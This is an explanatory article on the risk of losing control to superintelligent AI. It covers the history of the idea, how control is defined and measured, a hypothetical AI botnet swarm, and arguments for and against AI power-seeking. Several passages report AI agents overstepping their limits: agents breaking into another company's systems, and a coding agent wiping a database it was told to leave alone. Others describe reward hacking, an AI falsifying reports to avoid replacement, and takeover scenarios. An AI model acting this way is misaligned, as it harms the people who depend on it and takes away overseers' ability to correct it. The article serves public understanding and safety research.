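# Loss of control to superintelligent AI, and the outcomes between harmless tools and human extinction

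## Where the fear comes from and the terms it uses

Loss of control to superintelligent AI is the possibility that people will build machines far more capable than themselves and then be unable to direct, correct or stop them. Some writers expect that such machines would kill everyone. Others imagine people surviving under machine rule. The idea goes back at least to the 1860s, and for much of its history mainly novelists and a few mathematicians wrote about it. In September 2026 it was in the news again, this time with warnings from people who build the systems.

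Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning with a long post on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but unusually, two of Coxon's colleagues who were staying backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

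A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the essay's central worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei was extrapolating from that summer's security incidents, in which agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic kept training models but, as a first step, promised outside safety evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted whether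 a botnet on that scale was feasible.

These warnings are about different outcomes, although the news coverage treated them as the same. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about extinction. Amodei's botnet would be a disaster that people would survive and could perhaps repair. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press summary of the debate, Veiga (2026) named another fear, that AI could "subjugate the human race". Subjugation here means that people survive under AI rule they cannot contest or leave.

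Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when a loss of control might happen and no consensus on how likely it is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report described early signs of some of the relevant abilities in current systems, at levels too low for a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report predates the summer's incidents, so its assessment of current systems needs some updating, though its point about ambiguity holds up better.

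### Superintelligence, agents, tools and alignment

Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it does nothing else. An AI model that makes a breakthrough in mathematics, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026, is still not a superintelligence if people remain better at running a company or winning an argument. The term also means more than "artificial general intelligence", a loose name for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, because a superintelligence would have to surpass them by a wide margin.

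A tool does a bounded task when a person asks and pursues nothing beyond it. For example, a translation program turns a paragraph of Finnish into English and stops. An agent chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions toward a goal. A coding agent told to repair a faulty program can read the files, edit the code, run the tests and start over when they fail, all without supervision. The same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions people give it.

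An AI system has a "goal" if its actions push toward some result and it tries other routes when one is blocked. The word need not imply feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense.

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the objectives its developers or users intended, and misaligned when it pursues others. If a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list, an aligned agent finds unused appointment slots, while a misaligned one deletes patients from the list. The misaligned agent has no malice towards the patients, and it may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour through training and then test the result, rather than writing its objectives line by line. In the post that Nolan reported, Marks described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

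An AI can be aligned in this sense without being good. A system that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is aligned with the dictator. Amodei's plan, as Veiga summarised it, is for AI to follow "the commands and values of responsible people", so a lot depends on who counts as responsible.

When reporters write that an agent has "gone rogue", they mean, in Veiga's definition, that it has acted beyond the task someone gave it. This can last only a few hours and happen inside a test environment. It is much less serious than a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against the will of the people who held it.

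### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Bostrom

On 13 June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argued that machines descend from simpler machines, as the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People build more of the useful kinds and let the others die out, which affects machines as natural selection affects animals. People were also giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Butler thought this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans, and that humanity would then be the inferior race.

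Butler then described human life under the machines as comfortable. A person would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off domesticated than wild. The machines would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition. They would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. Butler saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery.

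The letter is partly a joke (it imagines two steam engines reproducing), and its closing demand that people immediately destroy every machine is hard to take at face value. Butler then argues, more sharply, that if people object that they cannot now do without machines, this proves their servitude has already begun. People in the letter give up their position gradually because each new machine is worth having, without any machine seizing power.

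Butler's argument reached Alan Turing through the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* traces the novel's "Book of the Machines" chapter to Butler's letter. Turing cited *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. The talk questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. Near the end, Turing supposed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs. He thought the machines would soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

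Butler predicted that machines would rise because they are useful. Turing based the prediction on their thinking instead, expecting them to become cleverer than people and keep improving. But he wrote only one sentence about machines taking control. He did not explain why a cleverer machine would do so rather than go on answering questions, or describe what people's lives would be like afterwards.

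In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), answered the people who dismissed Butler. They held that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in, and that people can therefore always intervene in a machine they have made. Wiener pointed to the checkers programs of the day, which adjusted their strategy based on past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

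Wiener's larger point was that a machine can finish its task long before people understand what it is doing, even if they may be able to understand any machine eventually. To stop it in time, they need a working switch and must know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the body sends no signal about where the limbs are. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. In his military example, engineers train a machine on a war game whose scoring differs from what the country wants, and the machine may win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival.

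Wiener concluded from these cases that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". This is the alignment problem, stated decades before the field took that name. It can arise even if the machine does not rebel and is not superintelligent. Wiener himself expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time.

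Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves holds up less well. He wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", recalling clever Greek slaves who ended up managing their Roman masters. But slavery frustrates a slave's own life, and a machine may have no such life to frustrate. Evidence from current systems is mixed. According to Nolan, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI say that their more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, but concede that the consequences can be worse when those models stray. Both companies are describing their own products shortly before selling shares to the public, but their claim is some evidence against a simple rule that more intelligence means less obedience.

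Bostrom's book turned these scattered warnings into one extended argument. It starts with a "seed" AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom separated an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argued that power and resources are instrumentally useful for a very wide range of final goals. A cleverer machine might therefore take control because control would help it do whatever it was already doing, a reason Turing had not given. Humanity's one advantage, in Bostrom's account, is that it moves first and can set the starting conditions.

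Bostrom's book also uses horses as an example. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* cites the passage, in which carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive, but cars and tractors then replaced them and the horse population collapsed. These horses had lost what keeps Butler's horse safe, its master's need for it. Bostrom told the magazine that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely.

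### The argument without the film version

The serious argument for this fear does not depend on machines hating people. Butler's machines are free of evil passions, and Wiener's bottle factory has no attitude toward its owner. The argument does not depend on metal bodies either, since the swarm in Amodei's essay would need only computers and a network. Machines that hate people are familiar from fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends in a revolt of manufactured workers, and in *The Terminator* (1984) a machine intelligence wages war on the survivors of a nuclear attack.

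This cuts both ways. "Why would a machine hate us?" is no reply to Wiener or Bostrom, because neither of them supposed that it would. But once hatred is out of the story, something else has to explain why a machine would act against people, and the explanation has to be argued for. In plain terms the argument runs:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will act as agents with goals.
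3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Power helps with most goals, so such systems will have a reason to seek it.
5. Such systems could take power and keep it.

The argument depends on every premise, so its conclusion that AI systems would take over is no more probable than the least probable premise. Critics who think AI will stay a collection of tools reject the second premise, and those who trust developers to get the goals right reject the third. The doubts Sabin reported about a botnet apply to the fifth, because they concern what an attacker could do with the world's computers, whatever the attacker's goals. Hubinger's admission is relevant to the third premise but not to the fifth.

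Even if the chain were broken, people could still drift into the kind of dependence Butler described, on systems that have no goals, or a small group could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Either could leave most people without a say, even though no machine had taken power for itself.

The five premises also don't cover what happens to people once an AI system holds power. An argument that people would go extinct needs a further premise, for instance that the system would use up what people need to live in pursuing its goals, or that it would see living people as a threat. Subjugation requires a different premise, that the system would have some reason to keep people alive and under its rule. Butler suggested one such reason, that the machines would need human labor, but he thought this need might not last.

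## What it means to lose control, and by how much

People use "loss of control" for human extinction, for a ruinous week on the internet and for the comfortable servitude in Butler's letter. The term can cover all three because people seldom define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the research literature, including papers that discuss loss of control at length. They define being in control as being able to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

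Each qualification rules something out. Being unable to travel faster than light is not a loss of control, because such travel was never attainable. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. The one in control may be a person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues also count an AI agent if it behaves as though it has goals. They leave the standards for "plausibly" and "reliably" to context.

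### The four parts of control

On this account, control has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when they stop making sense. The second is a working loop of sensing, deciding, acting, and sensing again to find out what the action changed. (Wiener's comparison with ataxia described a loop without the sensing.) The third is enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances arise. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, after a law the cybernetician Ross Ashby stated in 1956. A heating system lacks it if it can cope with an ordinary winter but not a blizzard, or if it takes the temperature only once a year. Fourth, if several parts share the work, their goals must fit the goal of the whole.

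Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its food supply. The system forecasts demand, orders from farms and wholesalers, dispatches lorries and sets warehouse stock levels. The city council wants affordable food in every district, every day.

The council could first lose its ability to set the system's goals. After a flood, it decides it would rather have three weeks of food reserves than the lowest possible prices. But the supplier built the system to minimise cost, nobody left in the administration knows how to change that target, and a replacement would take two years. The council can still pass resolutions about food, but they no longer affect food deliveries.

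The loop can break at any of its steps. If the system estimates demand from a shopping app, its figures will miss elderly people who pay in cash. It may keep ordering by the rule that worked last year even though its data show a shortage coming. Or it may order the right food and send it to the wrong depot.

Capacity runs out, for example, when snow closes the motorways for five days and the warehouses hold only two days of stock because spare stock costs money. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do, and only the second counts as capacity. A city with a hundred idle lorries therefore lacks capacity if a spending cap keeps them parked.

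Misalignment between a system's components is the hardest failure to spot. One component sets prices, and because food sells for more in rich districts, more of it goes there. Another cuts stock to save money while a third builds it up to prevent shortages. The poor districts run short even though each component does what its designers asked.

In these cases the AI does not resist anyone, and an engineer could switch it off at any time. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and many of their real examples are ordinary business mistakes. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Service then deteriorated, especially on unusual cases, which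 Klarna had too little capacity to handle. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

A definition this broad also covers a broken thermostat and a parliament that cannot pass a bill. Chin and colleagues accept this, and argue that because nobody ever has complete control, any claim that control has been lost must specify who lost it and at what level. They use the *Titanic* as an example. If four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably not of the ship. The iceberg opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers might still have reached New York.

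A more serious weakness is that the definition measures success against the goals people set, and people adjust their goals to what they can get. If an AI government forbade the city to grow its own food and the citizens stopped wanting to, they would still be setting attainable goals and achieving them. Chin and colleagues treat the inability to set goals in one area as a partial loss, so their framework can cover this case, but only if someone remembers that the choice once existed.

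### Control over an AI and control over what people need

Most definitions in the AI literature concern whether people can control the AI itself by constraining what it does. Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can control the things they want from the world, such as a steady supply of food. People can have either kind of control without the other.

The council in the example can switch the AI off, but if the city has no other way of feeding itself, people will go hungry within days. The council therefore has very little control over the food, even though it controls the AI.

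The reverse case is more contentious. Chin and colleagues think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a shepherd with a good dog moves the whole flock without directing any single sheep. This seems right for details, since a council doesn't need to approve the route of each lorry. But if nobody can direct the AI at all, the city has food only for as long as the system happens to deliver it, and nobody can change what the system does when residents want something different. The first of the four requirements is then no longer met.

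People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. Judges in such a court have more evidence than they can check, even though no AI runs the court. So people could lose control of institutions they depend on even if all five premises of the takeover argument were false.

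### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Official definitions differ on whether control counts as lost only if people cannot get it back. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from the same year, uses almost the same wording. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention regaining it.

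The definitions differ on a real case cited by Stix and colleagues, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the model, but the Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such small events, since the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right about the intention, but the definition's wording sets no minimum severity.

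The phrase "no clear path" is also a problem because a path can become clear later. Stix and colleagues discuss a published scenario in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually take the systems offline. Nobody would have a clear path back to control in the first week of such a crisis, but people would have regained it some months later, so whether the event meets the definition depends on when it is assessed. It is simpler to say that people have lost control once they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems, and to treat their chances of regaining it as a separate question.

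### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when the AI works against human oversight. For example, the food system might falsify its stock reports to keep the council from replacing it. In a passive loss, people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. The food system's reports might be accurate but always reassuring, so the council stops reading them. The old planners retire, the city hires no new ones, and after ten years nobody in the city can run a warehouse without the AI.

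Some experiments suggest that people lose skills when they hand tasks over to AI. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which participants worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, these participants then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The task was small and the period short, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to a city's planners. Klarna was able to hire people again, which suggests that a passive loss of control is reversible as long as the skills still exist somewhere.

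Passive loss of control may have no identifiable beginning, whereas active loss involves an adversary that someone might catch. Stix and colleagues therefore call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", and Chin and colleagues describe it, at the scale of humanity, as a build-up of local handovers that were often sensible individually. Other researchers call this gradual disempowerment. An off switch can help against a system that falsifies its reports if people find out in time, but it does little for people who cannot manage without the system.

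### Twelve scenarios on one scale

Stix and colleagues also tried to measure how bad a loss of control would be. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explained step by step how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage.

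Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI and any process it has set off. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up. They used dollars as a stand-in for both axes because worse disasters and longer ones cost more. Half of the estimates came from existing studies of the same or similar disasters, and half were their own rough calculations.

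The damages differ so widely that the scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of one dollar scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Every tenfold increase adds about 7 points. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, therefore scores 71, although its damage is less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Two boundaries divide the scale into three grades. The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62 on the scale. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

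| Grade | What it covers | Score | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below 62 | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From 62 to just under 100 | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent | 100 | 4 |

The deleted database is a deviation, and Stix and colleagues would not call it a loss of control. The eight bounded scenarios are two pandemics, two critical infrastructure failures, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction.

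This is good evidence that specialists who write about loss of control do not mean only extinction. It does not show which outcome is most likely, and the researchers make no claim about that. Twelve is a small sample, and the filter favoured extinction because, as they point out, its harm is unusually easy to quantify. They also infer from the empty bottom grade that the term does not cover small events, but the evidence for this is weaker than they think. They had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people writing about that are unlikely to discuss an event as small as one company losing data.

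The chart's biggest limitation is that its two axes, severity and persistence, show the same measurement. The published scenarios contained so little information about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show a severe but brief disaster or a mild but permanent condition.

### Survival under permanent AI rule

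A mild but permanent loss of control is close to the domestication that Butler described. If the economy kept growing under the machines, there would be no economic damage, and the formula would put the outcome at the bottom of the scale. Because the formula also uses economic damage as a proxy for persistence, it would rate permanent AI rule as easy to interrupt.

Stix and colleagues did not try to place this case in their scheme. They left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", and their example of the top grade is extinction. They describe the upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which would seem to include permanent rule by AI. But the top grade also requires maximal severity, and a life like that of Butler's contented horse does not meet that requirement. So people who survive under a permanent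 AI government, whether gentle or cruel, have no clear place in the scheme.

Outcomes are easier to compare with three separate questions: how much harm people suffer, how reversible the situation is, and who decides how people live afterwards.

Harm includes deaths, suffering and poverty, and dollars are a reasonable first measure of some of it. In judging whether a loss of control is reversible, stopping the AI, repairing the damage and restoring people's authority should be considered separately. For example, a government might shut down an AI that had started a war and regain full authority, but it could not bring back the million people killed in the war.

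The answer to "who decides?" might be ordinary human institutions, a small group of people, an AI system, or nobody in particular. The answer can be bad even when no one is suffering. Philosophers call living under another's unchecked power to interfere "domination", even if the other never uses that power. Who decides matters even to someone who thinks that only people's welfare matters, and even while life is good, because whoever decides can also refuse to give control back.

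Extinction and Butler's domestication are both permanent, but they differ in how much harm they do and who is in charge afterward. Extinction kills everyone, leaving no people for anyone to govern. Domestication may do little harm, but machines decide everything important. Deleting a database does slight harm, and the owner can usually restore it from a backup. The same people are still in charge the next day.

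### A contained emergency on the internet

Amodei's warning that a botnet swarm could take over the internet describes a loss of control more severe than the deleted database but less severe than permanent AI rule. In the essay, which Franzen identifies as *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Veiga reports that the warning applies unless companies devote more time to safeguards.

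The damage Amodei feared would make the event a bounded loss of control, since $100 billion scores 75 on the Apollo scale and $900 billion scores 81. Even $900 billion is less than a five-hundredth of the $550 trillion at the top of the scale.

Botnets are old, and criminals often use them to flood a website with traffic until it fails. About a decade ago, the malware Mirai spread by trying common factory-set usernames and passwords. Its early version captured large numbers of cameras and routers with only 64 combinations. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning, reports that on 19 March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices. Strangers had rented out the devices for attacks while the owners kept paying for the electricity.

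Whether a swarm could do much more than this depends partly on what "take over" means. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that seizing the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough to have a global effect. These views are compatible, because a swarm could fall far short of seizing the internet and still cause losses approaching those in the essay.

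There are precedents for recovery. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry in 2017 and later worked on several botnet takedowns. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published on his blog, MalwareTech, he argues that cyberattacks have always been automated and that the defences which stop even the fastest of them do not need AI. He was not replying to Amodei's essay, which appeared nine days later. His argument may not fully apply to a swarm of capable agents. WannaCry had a built-in flaw, a check for an unregistered web address, and it stopped spreading once Hutchins registered the address. Capable agents might notice that a method had stopped working and write another.

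However, a swarm depends on resources that WannaCry did not need. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost almost nothing to run once they have spread, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use an open model, which anyone can download, no provider can do that, but someone still has to pay for the computing. This constraint would be weaker if the agents could steal computing power too. They could run a large AI model on a hijacked data centre, though not on a hijacked camera, but a data centre has a fixed location and an owner who can cut its power.

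Recovery would require roughly the same four things as control. Defenders would have to detect which machines were infected, using communications that the swarm had not corrupted. Someone would need the authority to disconnect those machines in several countries at once, as in the March operation. Engineers would have to repair devices faster than the swarm reinfected them, since Amodei's botnet is persistent. And the companies and governments involved would have to want the same thing, which is doubtful if a company loses its income whenever it takes a service offline.

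They would also have to avoid making matters worse. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI border monitoring becomes unreliable. It sends in troops as a replacement, which alarms the neighbouring state and leads to war. The equivalent here would be cutting off whole national networks for weeks, which could do more damage than the botnet.

If all this worked, the answers to the three questions would be heavy harm, a reversible loss, and human institutions still deciding how people live. The second and third answers would change if the swarm held computing power that nobody could find or switch off. They would also be less certain in a world that had already gone through a passive loss of control. A city that can still organize food deliveries by telephone and paper can disconnect its networks for a week while engineers clean them, but a city that no longer has human planners would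 have to leave the infected system running or go hungry.

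## Why a capable AI system might seek power

The AI that ran the imaginary city's food supply never tried to stop the council from switching it off, but a takeover would require systems that did. Three premises of the takeover argument explain why they might: capable systems will act as agents with goals, some of those goals will conflict with what people want, and power is useful for achieving most goals. Critics have challenged all three premises, with more success against some than others.

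### Why developers build agents

A company can use an AI agent in place of an employee because the agent can act on its answers, while an AI that only answers questions leaves that to someone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes the usual way of turning a language model into an agent. The user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

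The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades and now calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, thinks goals are nearly unavoidable in capable AI systems. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) treats solving problems over a long period as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. For example, Stockfish, the top chess program, keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and when one plan fails it finds another. A system managing a two-year engineering project would need the same persistence, because suppliers would fail to deliver and designs would not work.

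MIRI argues that an AI's persistence in pursuing a goal also makes it dangerous. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just like a wall. Engineers could not simply remove the dangerous part, because the AI would use the same skills to work around a late delivery as to work around a supervisor.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not take this form. In his 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services, many separate systems each do a bounded task and together provide what people hoped to get from a single superintelligence. In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third design the trial, with people choosing what to do at each step. None of these services would have any use for power outside its task.

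In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini contrast Drexler's view with that of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are better at complex real-world tasks, which gives developers a reason to build them, and that training a system on such tasks might produce goals even if nobody intended it. Drexler may well be right that bounded services could do most of the useful work, but the question is what people will build. Every human decision between two services takes time, which a competitor can save by automating it. AI companies already sell agents, so Drexler's model now looks more like a proposal for making the industry safer than a forecast of how it will develop.

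### How single-minded an agent would be

Another objection is that developers will build systems with goals, but these may not be the kind of goals the argument requires. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the argument needs something close to a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it expects to score highest on a single fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Such an agent has a use for anything that could raise its score, which might include every resource in the universe. But nothing physical can do the necessary calculations, so every real system falls short of this ideal, some of them very far short.

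Grace describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system at the far end keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Between these extremes, Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as raising its hands when it enters the kitchen. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it.

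Customers might prefer AI systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If single-minded systems tend to cause expensive surprises, companies have a commercial reason not to build them.

One reply is that an inconsistent agent does badly by its own standards, so it has a reason to make itself more consistent until it resembles a maximiser. Grace doubts that a series of repairs would make the agent consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, and prefers oranges to pears, but prefers pears to apples. If it notices that something is wrong with its view of oranges and moves them level with pears, its preferences are still circular. Tarsney assumes maximising agents in his own proofs, but he also doubts that enough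 optimisation must produce them.

One of the futures sketched in Grace's essay now looks dated. In it, there is little demand for agents because most customers want systems that turn one kind of input into another, as image generators do. The distinction between persistence and maximisation has held up better. MIRI shows why useful agents will be persistent, but an agent can work on a faulty program for a day without having any use for the rest of the world. Even Stockfish, which more computing power would help to win, never tries to acquire any, because its search covers only moves on the board. To be dangerous in the way MIRI describes, an agent would also need to plan in the real world, taking into account the computers it runs on and the people who can switch them off.

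### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end. The thesis is a reply to the many people who find it hard to believe that a brilliant machine could devote itself to something pointless or cruel. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI that is as intelligent as one likes but whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish has become much better at chess over the years, but its goal is still to win.

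The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but writers sometimes use it as if it were about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Someone could train a dog to fetch only left shoes, but we can't infer from this what most dogs fetch. Gallow similarly argues that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want one of the countless other things it could want. Orthogonality means we can't rely on intelligence to bring good values with it, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

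In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for extinction risk uses two different ideas of intelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires general intelligence. But the claim that intelligence can serve any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow from them.

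Under Bales and colleagues' interpretation, general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A machine that could outwit every government could presumably also question whether making paperclips was worth pursuing, and might then drop the goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a related difficulty the "wise fool" problem, in which the imagined machine is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so.

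Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such moral self-examination, even though they had general intelligence. Relying on reflection is also a problem because an agent needs some standard to judge whether its goal is worth pursuing. If that standard is the goal it already has, the goal will pass. The agent might have other standards, perhaps learned from human writing, but those would come from its training, and an equally intelligent system with different training might lack them. A takeover would require planning, persuasion and engineering, and none of them obviously depends on a willingness to revise one's final goals.

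Müller and Cannon therefore do not refute the argument, but they do show that its older versions neglected the effect of training on human writing. Unlike a paperclip machine built from scratch, which would have no reason to care about ethics, a model trained on a large part of what people have written has at least absorbed ideas it could use to reflect on ethics.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

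Whether an AI system's goals go wrong depends on how developers instil them. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is a proxy, something the developer can measure that usually goes along with what they want.

In a case described by Bales and colleagues, designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which usually reflect good play. But the system learned to keep collecting points by steering the boat in circles, and it did not win the race.

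A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent rewarded in training for opening chests, which required keys. The agent also came to value keys for their own sake. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, an agent that valued only chests would have behaved much like one that also valued keys, so the reward could not easily distinguish between them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report on the Alignment Forum, makes the more general point that a system's behaviour leaves many aspects of its goals undetermined.

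MIRI bases its main argument for misaligned superintelligence on this gap. It argues that developers "grow" AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot tell what goals a system has by inspecting its network. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting a chosen goal into the system. Stories about wishes granted too literally are about outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence pursue even a badly chosen goal.

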